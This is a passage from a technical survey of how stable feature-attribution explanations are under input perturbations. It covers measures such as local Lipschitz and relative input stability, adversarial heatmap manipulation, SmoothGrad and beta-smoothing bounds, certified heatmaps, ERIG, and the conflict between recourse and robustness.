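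The experiments cover 50 examples from each of four tabular datasets. For random forests, SHAP is at least as stable as LIME on every example from Churn and Diabetes, 96 per cent from Mobile and 74 per cent from Heart. LIME is at least as stable as SHAP on no examples from Churn or Diabetes, 16 per cent from Mobile and 36 per cent from Heart. Ties count for both methods, so the two percentages for a dataset can add up to more than 100. The results for support vector machines are nearly the same. DiCE, which derives its scores from edits that would change the prediction, often does little better than random scores.

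SHAP gets a perfect separability result on Churn and Diabetes because, with the sample size used, its scores are almost identical from run to run. Any deterministic method does equally well if no two features tie. Sensitivity analysis, for example, would get a perfect result at (1.05, 1.0), even though its scores jump at a nearby point. Separability is therefore worth checking before continuity, because it shows how much of a measured change comes from the method's own noise.

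### Neighbours unlike real data

A perturbed input may be close to a real one and still be unlike anything in the training data. The model's behaviour on such an input is partly accidental, and so is the explanation. The finite-sample version of the local Lipschitz estimate avoids this problem by using only real examples. It works for tables with many similar rows but is poorly suited to photographs, because two real photographs are almost never within a small radius of each other.

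The same concern applies to attribution methods that themselves alter the input. Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, argue that occlusion is unsuitable for explaining Alzheimer's diagnoses from brain scans. Blanking out part of a healthy brain removes tissue, as the disease does, so the altered scan may deserve a different diagnosis.

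Their alternative, the Swap Test, uses a reference scan from the opposite class. The program copies a cube of the patient's scan into the same place in the reference scan and records the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease. It repeats this for every position and averages the results over five reference scans. This works because the scans are aligned, so the same structures are in nearly the same places.

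Nigri and colleagues then slightly perturb 50 scans and measure how much the heatmaps change. Their formula is the 2017 ratio, but they describe the measurement as a plain L2 distance between heatmaps. For comparison, they also compute the average distance between the heatmaps of different scans, which is 30.6.

| Network | Swap Test | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, stacked slices | 16.9 | 30.4 |
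| VGG16, stacked slices | 17.4 | 24.9 |
| AlexNet, 3D | 16.0 | 37.9 |
| VGG16, 3D | 15.5 | 41.9 |

For both 3D networks, the occlusion heatmaps of a scan and its perturbed copy differ more than heatmaps of different scans usually do. Few other studies provide such a reference value, and without it a doctor could not interpret an average distance of 16.

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that occlusion is continuous for any continuous model. The limit on how fast occlusion scores can change is twice the model's own limit, and a network's output can change very steeply on blanked-out scans, which were not in its training data. Averaging over five references probably also makes the Swap Test's scores more stable. However, its heatmap can change abruptly where the prediction flips, because the test takes its references from healthy people if the model predicts disease and from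 patients if it predicts health.

### Scores that allow for the model's behaviour

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be robust if the model is not. They answer that it depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones. Someone using the model to learn about what it predicts needs to see the features it uses consistently, and may want explanations that are more stable than the model.

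Xu-Darme and co-authors, in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023), take the engineer's side. They require similar explanations for similar model behaviour, instead of for similar inputs, and propose a measure called local surrogate stability. It treats the attribution scores as slopes. From an input x, they predict the model's output at a nearby point m as

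P(m; x) = f(x) + R(x) · (m − x)

where the dot stands for multiplying feature by feature and adding up. The measure takes a neighbour x′, sets m halfway between x and x′, and predicts the output there from both ends:

LSS(x) = max over x′ of |P(m; x) − P(m; x′)| / ‖x − x′‖₂

Some algebra shows that the numerator equals the difference between the actual change in the output, f(x′) − f(x), and the change predicted by the average of the two explanations. The numerator can therefore stay small however much the explanation changes, as long as the average still predicts the actual change.

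For the pair (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), the gradients at both points predict an output of 1.005 at the midpoint, so the numerator is zero even though the scores have switched completely. Over all neighbours of (1.05, 1.0) within 0.1, the gradient's value is at most 0.71, compared with 40 for the local Lipschitz estimate. The measure also penalises constant explanations. A map of zeros predicts no change anywhere, so its value is the model's steepest rate of change, whereas its local Lipschitz estimate would be zero, the best possible score.

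But the assumption that scores are slopes puts other methods at a disadvantage. At (1.3, 1.0), deep Taylor gives scores of (0.8, 0.5), while the slopes are (1, 0). Its scores are smooth there, but its local surrogate stability is about 0.58, worse than the gradient's value of zero, because its scores are not meant to be slopes.

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) applies both measures to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention weights to set how much each patch draws on the others. Rollout multiplies the attention weights through the layers to give a heatmap, and SAW does the same after weighting them by gradients for the chosen class. Gradient × relevance combines gradients with LRP. RFEM, the authors' own method, is a version of rollout that keeps only unusually high attention values. The test images come from MexCulture,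 which contains photographs of Mexican buildings, and SALICON, which contains scenes with several objects. Lower values are better.

| Method | Local Lipschitz, MexCulture | Local Lipschitz, SALICON | Surrogate stability, MexCulture | Surrogate stability, SALICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM | 1.76 | 1.29 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |
| Rollout | 2.34 | 1.53 | 0.0019 | 0.0026 |
| SAW | 3.79 | 3.23 | 0.0019 | 0.0026 |
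| AttnLRP | 6.11 | 2.71 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.22 | 4.17 | 0.0050 | 0.0030 |
| Gradient × relevance | 13.51 | 10.29 | 0.0020 | 0.0032 |

By the local Lipschitz estimate, RFEM is about eight times as stable as gradient × relevance on both collections. The two most stable methods use no information from the output layer and give the same heatmap for every class. This removes one source of change but also leaves out part of what an explanation is supposed to show. A version of RFEM that uses class information has an estimate of 3.59 on MexCulture, about the same as SAW. AttnLRP ranks fourth among the six methods in the table on MexCulture but third on SALICON, ahead of SAW.

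RFEM's best continuity score is surprising because its thresholding is the most discontinuous step in any of the methods compared. RFEM sets each attention value to 1 if it reaches a threshold and to 0 otherwise, so the heatmap jumps when a value crosses the threshold. The good score must mean that values seldom crossed a threshold in tested neighbours close to the original image, or that the jumps were small relative to the distances between the images.

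Local surrogate stability barely separates the methods, and on MexCulture four of the six score within 0.0001 of each other. The large number of input dimensions may be the reason. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a random step in that many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed heatmap. If Ayyar and colleagues sampled neighbours at random, every explanation predicted almost no change in the output, so the score depended almost entirely on the actual change, which is the same for all methods.

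### Relative scores and whether rankings agree

Relative input stability was meant to make scores comparable across methods and datasets. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) test it on uncertainty attributions, which score each feature by its contribution to the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. To get these attributions, they run a network many times with random neurons (dropout) or individual weights (dropconnect) switched off, explain each run, and take the variance of each feature's scores across runs.

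Schiller and colleagues match neighbours by uncertainty because these attributions explain uncertainty. They generate 50 perturbed copies of each input and keep those whose predictive variance differs from the original's by less than 0.05. This looks stricter than requiring the same class, but it may exclude few neighbours in practice, because the variance of a probability can never exceed 0.25 and was usually small on MNIST.

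Their results below are for a network that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements, and are averaged over five training runs with 100 test samples each. Lower values of relative input stability are better. Repeatability is the rank correlation between runs on the same input, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Relative input stability, dropout | Relative input stability, dropconnect | Repeatability, dropout |
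|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 24.1 | 45.9 | 0.961 |
| Integrated Gradients | 25.9 | 35.3 | 0.967 |
| Gradient × input | 26.2 | 43.5 | 0.966 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 510.4 | 172.8 | 0.128 |

SHAP appears to be five to seven times as stable as the next best method, yet the order of its features is essentially random from run to run. SHAP gives all 11 features nearly the same score. The entropy of its scores, which measures how evenly they are spread, is 2.38 out of a maximum of 2.40. This may explain both results, because small changes to nearly equal scores can reorder the features while remaining small in relative terms. Even scores don't guarantee a good stability result, since LIME's are almost as even and it ranks last.

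Schiller and colleagues find that a few extreme values largely determine the averages, and conclude that the mean is the wrong summary. The standard deviation across samples is about nine times the mean on the wine data and more than 21 times the mean on MNIST. The ranking of the methods also changes from sample to sample. On the wine data, the average rank correlation is 0.14, compared with 0.77 for their measure of how concentrated the scores are.

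On MNIST, nearly all methods score 0.000. Schiller and colleagues suggest that the measure may be insensitive in high dimensions or that the attributions may really be this steady. Dividing by the pixel values could also explain the zeros. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, with a value of zero unless the programmer has shifted the scale. If the code adds 0.000001 to avoid dividing by zero, brightening one black pixel by 0.01 counts as a relative change of 10,000. The denominator becomes huge, and the score rounds to zero. Zeros among the attribution scores have the opposite effect. Sensitivity analysis on max(x₁, x₂) always gives one input a score of zero, so any change in that score would produce an enormous value.

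LIME's low ranking is the most consistent finding across studies. It did worst on MNIST in 2018 and on the wine data in 2026, and it was less repeatable than SHAP in most of Conti and colleagues' comparisons. SHAP's ranking relative to gradient methods varies between studies. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found methods like SHAP less stable than gradient methods, but SHAP was far ahead on the wine data. However, the wine scores explain uncertainty, and SHAP's repeatability on that data makes its lead hard to believe.

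Schiller and colleagues recommend using several measures together and propose perturbations that stay close to real data. Replacing the mean with the median would limit the effect of extreme values, but in the example with 100 inputs it would give sensitivity analysis a perfect score of zero. It is more informative to report the whole distribution of scores, along with the radius, distance, scaling and number of neighbours tried.

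## Worst-case perturbations and methods that smooth explanations

Randomly sampled neighbours rarely include the worst case when an input has thousands of features. Two groups therefore searched for it directly, and both published their results in 2019. They looked for barely visible changes to an image that strongly altered the heatmap but left the prediction almost the same. Their results prompted much of the later work on smoothing explanations.

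### The 2019 experiments

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that propagates differences from a reference input. SqueezeNet gave the altered photographs the same labels, with no significant change in confidence, but the heatmaps often moved to parts of the picture that a person would consider irrelevant. In one photograph of a truck, the highest scores moved to a cloud above it.

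As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 (on a scale of 0 to 255). For all three methods, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after had less than 30 per cent in common on average. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 × 224 picture would share about 2 per cent. This measure overstates the damage, because many pixels near the cut-off can swap places while the heatmap keeps its overall shape, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise left the shape largely intact. Changes found by search did far more damage than random noise, both on this measure and on rank correlation. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to disturb, and the small images of CIFAR-10 were less vulnerable than ImageNet photographs.

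Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, perturbed images to produce heatmaps chosen in advance. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. They tested six methods on the classifier VGG-16, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures for each method. The methods were the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns before propagating backward. The heatmaps closely matched their targets for all six. Every picture kept its predicted class, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001. Results for the gradient were comparable on three other networks.

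The LRP result is the most surprising, because Dombrowski and colleagues used the z⁺ rule in every layer except the first, and on the network for max(x₁, x₂) that rule's scores never changed by more than √2 times the distance between the inputs. That limit does not carry over to VGG-16, because VGG-16 is much deeper and has biases. Even where the rule remains continuous, its scores can evidently change fast enough to produce a different heatmap for a picture that looks the same.

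### How curvature limits the change

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the gradient results by the shape of the set of inputs that share a prediction. For max(x₁, x₂) and a prediction of 1.01, this set is an L-shaped line with its corner at (1.01, 1.01). The gradient is perpendicular to the line, so it is (1, 0) on one arm and (0, 1) on the other. The inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) lie on different arms, so the gradient turns by a right angle at the corner between them.

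In a network with many inputs the line becomes a surface, and a ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. To get a finite limit, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that approximates it:

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

The larger β is, the more closely softplus follows ReLU. Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its own length, which keeps the pattern of the heatmap and discards its scale. For two nearby inputs p and q with exactly equal predictions, they prove that

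‖n(p) − n(q)‖₂ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

Here λ_max is the strongest curvature of the surface near the two inputs, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route between them along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The proof also requires that the gradient's length stay above some positive number.

With β = 10, the corner in the example becomes a curve. Its curvature at the diagonal is β/√2 ≈ 7.1, the same as that of a circle of radius 0.14. The two inputs are about 0.014 apart, so the normalised gradient can change by at most about 0.1 between them. With β = 100, the radius shrinks to 0.014 and the limit on the change rises tenfold, to about 1.

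The bound also depends on the distance along the surface. On the original L-shaped line, the two inputs are 0.02 apart along the line and 0.0141 apart in a straight line. On a strongly folded surface, two almost identical pictures can be far apart along the surface, and the bound then allows a large change in the heatmap.

The theorem covers only the gradient and only pairs of inputs with equal predictions, so it is a strict form of the matched-prediction reading. C can be very large in a deep network. A smaller β lowers the upper limit, but the actual change may not fall in proportion.

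Ghorbani and colleagues give a related account based on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. If the input changes by a small δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ. They add that the worst case grows with the number of pixels. One example is a model g(w · x), which applies a curved function g to a weighted sum, where w has d equal weights and length 1. If each pixel can change by ε, random changes typically move the weighted sum by about ε, but the worst combination moves it by ε√d. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the worst combination moves the sum about 388 times as far as random changes typically do.

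This helps explain why random tests miss the worst case, but changing the input to a model this simple can't change the pattern in its heatmap. The gradient always points along w, so a change in the input multiplies every score by the same factor. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise the scores, which removes that factor. The pattern can change only if the model combines neurons with different weights, as the network for max(x₁, x₂) does.

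### Replacing ReLU by a smooth function

The simplest remedy, β-smoothing, follows from the theorem. The original model still makes the prediction, but the heatmap comes from a copy that uses softplus with a small β in place of every ReLU. For the max network with β = 10, the gradient scores are about (0.525, 0.475) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0.475, 0.525) at (1.00, 1.01). The ratio of the 2017 measure falls from 141 to 7.1.

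When Dombrowski and colleagues applied β-smoothing to the altered pictures, lowering β brought back heatmaps close to the originals for all six methods. They also repeated the search 100 times against the smoothed gradient and smoothed LRP. The resulting heatmaps resembled their targets less than before, although the changes to the pictures were as large or larger. β-smoothing requires one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad requires one of each for every noisy copy and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

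A β of about 1 worked well in their experiments, but the right value depends on the size of the numbers inside the network. For the max network at (1.01, 1.00), the copy with β = 10 outputs 1.07, close to the correct 1.01. With β = 1, the hidden neurons pass 1.76 to the output neuron, whose softplus raises it to 1.92, so the gradient is that of a rather different function.

Dombrowski and colleagues also prove a link to SmoothGrad. For a single ReLU neuron, averaging the gradient over a particular bell-shaped noise distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus neuron. For deeper networks, they don't prove a link but observe that the two methods produce similar-looking heatmaps.

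### Training smoother models

An engineer can instead train the model to be smoother. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, with softplus in place of ReLU and a penalty on a large Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The penalty needs softplus because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero everywhere except at the borders between its linear regions, where they do not exist. In tests with random perturbations, a stronger penalty made the heatmaps correlate more closely with the originals, and weight decay also helped.

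The main obstacle is the size of the Hessian. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) compares several training methods but computes the exact Hessian only for three tabular datasets. Its own method, R2ET, is designed to keep the feature ranking stable instead.

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) avoids the Hessian by limiting the curvature and slope of each layer, which together bound the curvature of the network. It measures normalised curvature, the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient. Scaling the model's output leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network can't lower it just by shrinking its scores. The resulting networks had more stable gradients and lost no accuracy on the training data. Softplus alone may also reduce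 accuracy only slightly. When Ghorbani and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network with it, test accuracy stayed at 73 per cent.

All of these methods target curvature, which matters for gradients. Methods that remove features need only a model whose output changes slowly. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, make this precise without requiring a bound that holds everywhere. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz if, for pairs of real inputs at most r apart,

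P( |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ ) ≥ 1 − α

For example, α = 0.05 allows 5 per cent of such pairs to break the limit L. Khan and colleagues define the "astuteness" of an explanation method in the same way, as the probability that the scores of two nearby inputs differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. They prove that exact Shapley values have an astuteness of at least 1 − β for λ = 2L√d. Here d is the number of features, distances are L2, and β (unrelated to the softplus setting) is at least α. They prove similar results for RISE and for methods such as occlusion that remove one feature at a time. In their experiments, smoother models made all of these methods more astute.

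The guarantee can be loose. For max(x₁, x₂), it allows a ratio of 2.83, while the true L2 maximum for Shapley values is 1.14. For an MNIST digit, it allows 56L. A more serious limitation is that β can exceed α, because Shapley values also depend on predictions for inputs with features removed. A model that is smooth on real inputs may therefore still get unstable scores, as with occlusion on brain scans.

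### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad removes the jump without changing the network. Suppose it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to both inputs of max(x₁, x₂). Each noisy copy has a gradient of (1, 0) if its first input is larger and (0, 1) otherwise. At (1.01, 1.00), the first input remains larger in about 53 per cent of copies, so the averaged scores are (0.53, 0.47). At (1.00, 1.01), they are (0.47, 0.53). The scores change by a total of 0.113 over a distance of 0.0141, a ratio of about 8.

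| Noise | Scores at (1.01, 1.00) | Ratio for this pair | Ratio as the points approach (1, 1) | Scores at (1.3, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | 141 | 798 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | 74 | 80 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | 8.0 | 8.0 | (0.98, 0.02) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0.58, 0.42) |

Reducing the noise tenfold makes the worst ratio ten times larger. But too much noise distorts the scores. At (1.3, 1.0), noise of 1 gives x₂ a score of 0.42, although x₂ would have to rise by 0.3 before it affected the output.

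The same argument works for any model whose gradient has a limited length. With infinitely many copies, SmoothGrad computes

S(x) = ∫ ∇f(a) p(a − x) da

where p is the bell curve of the noise. The gradient ∇f may jump, but x appears only in the bell curve. Moving the input slides the curve sideways, so most of the average stays the same and only the part where the old and new curves differ can change the scores. If M is the greatest L2 length of the gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then

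‖S(x) − S(x′)‖₂ ≤ M ∫ |p(a − x) − p(a − x′)| da ≤ 0.8 (M/σ) ‖x − x′‖₂

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves a result of this kind but gives the constant as M/(2σ), which is too small. In the example, M = 1 and σ = 0.1, so the paper's limit is 5, but the actual ratio in L2 terms is 5.64. The proof treats the integral of |p − q| for two densities as the total variation distance, which is only half of that integral. Restoring the factor of 2 gives M/σ = 10, which is valid but slightly looser than the limit of 8 from the formula above. The missing derivative on the diagonal is not the cause of the error, because a max function with a very slightly rounded corner gives practically the same ratio. The paper's main conclusion still holds, that SmoothGrad is Lipschitz with a constant that falls as the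 noise grows and does not depend on the number of features.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad matches a version of LIME called Continuous LIME, which draws Gaussian points around the input, weights them equally and fits a linear model with no limit on the number of features. With unlimited samples, each coefficient is the covariance between that feature and the prediction, divided by σ². Stein's lemma implies that this equals the average gradient that SmoothGrad computes, so the same Lipschitz bound applies. The theorem doesn't cover the default LIME program's first step, which sorts feature values into bins.

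They tested the theory on small networks trained on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping. The two methods agreed closely from about 100 samples, and the largest change in explanation between an input and 10 neighbours approached zero as the number of samples grew. The main experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 1. They had also scaled the features of the two real datasets to a standard deviation of 1, so each explanation averaged over a region about as wide as the whole dataset. With less noise, the explanations settled after fewer samples, although the theoretical bound is then looser. Sampling error probably mattered more than curvature for these networks.

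Sampling error is large in the max example too. With 50 noisy copies, the standard deviation of each score is 0.07, more than the real difference of 0.056 between the two inputs. Reusing the same noise for both inputs removes this error but leaves 50 small jumps, because each copy's gradient still switches when that copy crosses the diagonal. Each jump changes the scores by a total of 0.04 instead of 2. SmoothGrad with finitely many copies is therefore still discontinuous on a ReLU network, and only the average over infinitely many copies satisfies the bound.

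Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, add the noise to the network's weights instead, and choose its level so that accuracy drops by about 5 per cent relative to chance. They tested the idea on MNIST digits pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Method | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0763 | 0.341 | 0.627 |
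| SmoothGrad | 0.0590 | 0.347 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.0224 | 0.364 | 0.579 |
| Both combined | 0.0153 | 0.370 | 0.572 |

SmoothGrad reduced max-sensitivity by 23 per cent and NoiseGrad by 71 per cent. Faithfulness correlation, which measures how well the scores match the effect of removing features, rose slightly, but the differences are small next to its standard deviation of about 0.15. The averaged heatmaps also had lower sparseness, meaning they were more spread out.

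### Certified heatmaps

Averaging can also provide a certificate, a proof that no change within a given distance alters some property of the explanation. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. Cohen et al. showed in 2019 that this class can't change within a certain radius of the input. With two classes, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, p is the share of copies assigned to the most common class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

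For max(x₁, x₂), one could certify which input has the larger gradient score. At (1.3, 1.0) with noise of 0.1, x₁ has the larger score in 98.3 per cent of noisy copies, which certifies a radius of 0.21, exactly the distance to the diagonal x₁ = x₂. At (1.01, 1.00) the radius is only 0.007, which correctly indicates that the ranking there is fragile.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to heatmaps by treating attribution as a segmentation task, in which every pixel gets a label. It can then certify individual pixels, so a doctor could see which parts of a heatmap are guaranteed to keep their labels. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) instead averages heatmaps over uniform noise, which reduces finding the worst possible change within an L2 radius to a simple optimisation problem.

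These certificates apply to the smoothed heatmap, not the original method's heatmap. They also rely on probabilities estimated from a finite sample, so each certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, build the smoothing into the attribution formula. Their method, ERIG, follows a path from a baseline to the input in small steps. At each step it divides the change in the model's output among the features, using the weights

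wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the partial derivative for feature i. A small temperature τ gives most of the change to the features with the largest gradients, and a large τ spreads it evenly. The weights sum to 1, so the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction.

For a model with Lipschitz output and Lipschitz gradients, Myana and colleagues split the change in the scores into two parts. The part from the change in the output has a bound that does not depend on τ, and the part from the change in the weights has a bound proportional to 1/(2τ). A ReLU network doesn't have Lipschitz gradients, and in the max example ERIG's scores still jump. With a black baseline and τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, the scores are (0.59, 0.42) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0.42, 0.59) at (1.00, 1.01). This jump is about a sixth the size of the one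 in Integrated Gradients.

They compared ERIG with SmoothGrad and four path methods on 100 ImageNet pictures with 50 random perturbations each. Guided Integrated Gradients chooses a path that avoids large gradients, Blur Integrated Gradients moves from a blurred image to a sharp one, and IDGI divides each change in proportion to the squared gradients. The figures below are for two of the six networks, and lower is better:

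| Method | Max-sensitivity, ResNet-101 | Relative input stability, ResNet-101 | Max-sensitivity, ViT-Base | Relative input stability, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.468 | 20.6 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.372 | 88.4 | 0.217 | 20.3 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 12.5 | 0.065 | 7.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.045 | 12.5 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.009 | 15.9 |
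| ERIG | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 0.0003 | 4.9 |

Across the six networks, ERIG's max-sensitivity is 31 to 200 times lower than that of the next best method. But max-sensitivity depends on the scale of the scores. Measured by relative input stability, ERIG's advantage is only 1.4 to 12.7 times. On ResNet-101, SmoothGrad looks five times as stable as Integrated Gradients by max-sensitivity but less than a third as stable by relative input stability.

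Even the relative advantage may come partly from heatmaps that are nearly uniform. With τ = 3, a pixel with a gradient of 0.1 gets a weight only 0.3 per cent larger than a pixel with a gradient of zero. A uniform heatmap over 150,528 input values would match ERIG's max-sensitivity on ResNet-101 if the perturbation changed the output by just 0.03. Adding the same large amount to every score also improves relative stability, because it increases the heatmap's total without increasing the change between heatmaps. Subtracting each heatmap's mean before measuring would show how much of the advantage remains.

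Other tests would not reveal this problem. An explanation can satisfy conservation while spreading the prediction evenly over the input, and tests that insert or delete pixels depend only on how the pixels are ranked. ERIG performs about as well as the best baseline on such tests. It also matches object outlines about 28 per cent better than the next best method, but that test first rescales every heatmap to the range from 0 to 1, which removes the uniform part.

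ERIG's weights are never zero, so it violates Sensitivity-(b), the axiom that a feature the model ignores should get a score of zero. For max(x₁, x₂) at (100, 1), ERIG gives scores of about (58, 42), although x₂ has no effect anywhere along the path. Deep Taylor gives (99.5, 0.5) for the same input.

### Whether a smoothed heatmap explains the same model

The derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives, so SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the model. The copy's prediction for x is the original model's average prediction over noisy versions of x. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1.01, 1.00) with noise of 0.1, the copy predicts 1.06, while the original predicts 1.01. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes many methods as using such smooth surrogates, including Grad-CAM, which uses part of the network, and LRP,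 which modifies the network's structure.

Bykov and colleagues found that the noise usually recommended for SmoothGrad, 10 to 20 per cent of the signal, is enough to push inputs across the decision boundary and significantly reduce accuracy. The heatmap for a "boat" may then average gradients from copies that the model no longer labels "boat". Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, finds a similar trade-off for a different kind of stability. More noise makes heatmaps depend less on the random choice of training data, but takes them further from the plain gradient.

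Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken. As with max(x₁, x₂), the gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes at both inputs, and the two heatmaps differ because the network is fragile. On this view, smoothing the explanations hides a real weakness of the network.

A retrained network may use different features from the original, so its heatmap can be correct for the retrained network without explaining the original's decisions. This matters a great deal to an auditor who must explain a decision the original model has already made, but little to a hospital that has yet to choose a model and can deploy the smoother one.

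Defenders of smoothing reply that the plain gradient can be a worse guide to the model than an average of gradients over nearby inputs. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh et al., 2019), which introduced max-sensitivity, gives an example. Its function f(a, b) stays within 0.5 of the average of a and b, but rises in steps that each depend on only one input. At (20, 11.9) the function is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b does not matter. At (20, 12.1) the gradient is (0, 1). If b rises from 11.9 to 15.9, the function rises from 16 to 18. The gradient at the starting point predicts no change, while SmoothGrad, averaging over a very wide range, gives about (0.5, 0.5) and correctly predicts a rise of 2.

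The reply holds only for changes about as large as the steps, since a change of 0.05 in b at (20, 11.9) still has no effect. The noise should therefore match the size of the changes that the user wants to know about. Checking whether the blurred copy still resembles the model takes little extra computation, because SmoothGrad already runs the model on every noisy copy of the input. A program can report the average prediction alongside the heatmap, and a large difference between that average and f(x) would indicate that the heatmap describes a different function.

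## Where continuity conflicts with recourse and faithfulness

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can be continuous and also provide recourse, which means pointing each affected person towards a reachable change that gets them a better decision. Smoothing can also make a heatmap less faithful to the model it describes. The evidence for a conflict between continuity and faithfulness comes from experiments, and researchers disagree about what those experiments show.

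### Recourse sensitivity

Recourse means that a person can get a better decision from a model by changing their own input, for example by paying off a debt after being refused a loan. Fokkema and colleagues interpret a positive attribution score as advice to raise a feature and a negative score as advice to lower it.

A person with input x can move to any input y within a distance δ, subject to constraints C(x), such as that nobody can lower their age. A utility function u(x, y) measures what the move is worth, and the person is satisfied if it reaches a threshold τ. Utility could be the new prediction f(y), or the improvement f(y) − f(x). The inputs that are both reachable and good enough form the set

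T(x) = { y : ‖x − y‖₂ ≤ δ, y ∈ C(x), u(x, y) ≥ τ }

A method is recourse sensitive if, wherever T(x) is not empty,

R(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

This definition is lenient. The scores can have any length and point in any helpful direction, and they can be anything for a person who has no helpful change within reach. If continuity is not required, the definition is easy to satisfy by picking any y in T(x) and returning y − x.

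### A proof on a parabola

Let f(x) = x², where x is a single feature. Suppose people need f to be at least 1 and can change x by at most 1.2. Someone at 0.3 can move right to 1.5, where f is 2.25, but can move left only as far as −0.9, where f is 0.81. Only moving right works, so the score at 0.3 must be positive. At −0.3 only moving left works, so the score there must be negative.

A continuous score that is negative at −0.3 and positive at 0.3 must be zero somewhere in between. Everyone in between needs help, because f is at most 0.09 there. Everyone can also get it, because moving right works for anyone at −0.2 or above and moving left works for anyone at 0.2 or below. A score of zero therefore gives a person no direction to move in, even though at least one direction would work.

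A discontinuous score avoids the contradiction. For example, a method could return 1 for x ≥ 0 and −1 for x < 0. Everyone who needs help then gets correct advice, but people at x = 0.001 and x = −0.001 get opposite advice.

The conflict depends on how far people can move. If the limit is below 1, nobody close to zero can reach the target, so the score may pass through zero there, and R(x) = x is both continuous and recourse sensitive. If the limit is 2 or more, everyone can reach the target by moving right, so R(x) = 1 works. The conflict arises only when the limit is at least 1 but less than 2. Fokkema and colleagues use the same parabola but assume that people want to raise f by τ from their starting point. The conflict then arises for every limit δ of at least √τ, because someone far enough to the left of zero cannot raise f by moving right within that limit.

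The proof uses only continuity, so it also rules out every Lipschitz version of the requirement. Comparing only inputs with similar predictions does not avoid this result, because f is continuous and inputs that are close enough together already have nearly equal predictions.

### The general theorem

The theorem holds for any δ > 0 and any τ, under four conditions:

- People can change all features freely, or at most k features, or move only in certain directions.
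- Utility depends on x and y only through the predictions f(x) and f(y).
- There are two prediction values such that moving from one to the other satisfies a person and staying put does not.
- The input space contains a straight segment longer than δ, and people on it can move anywhere along it.

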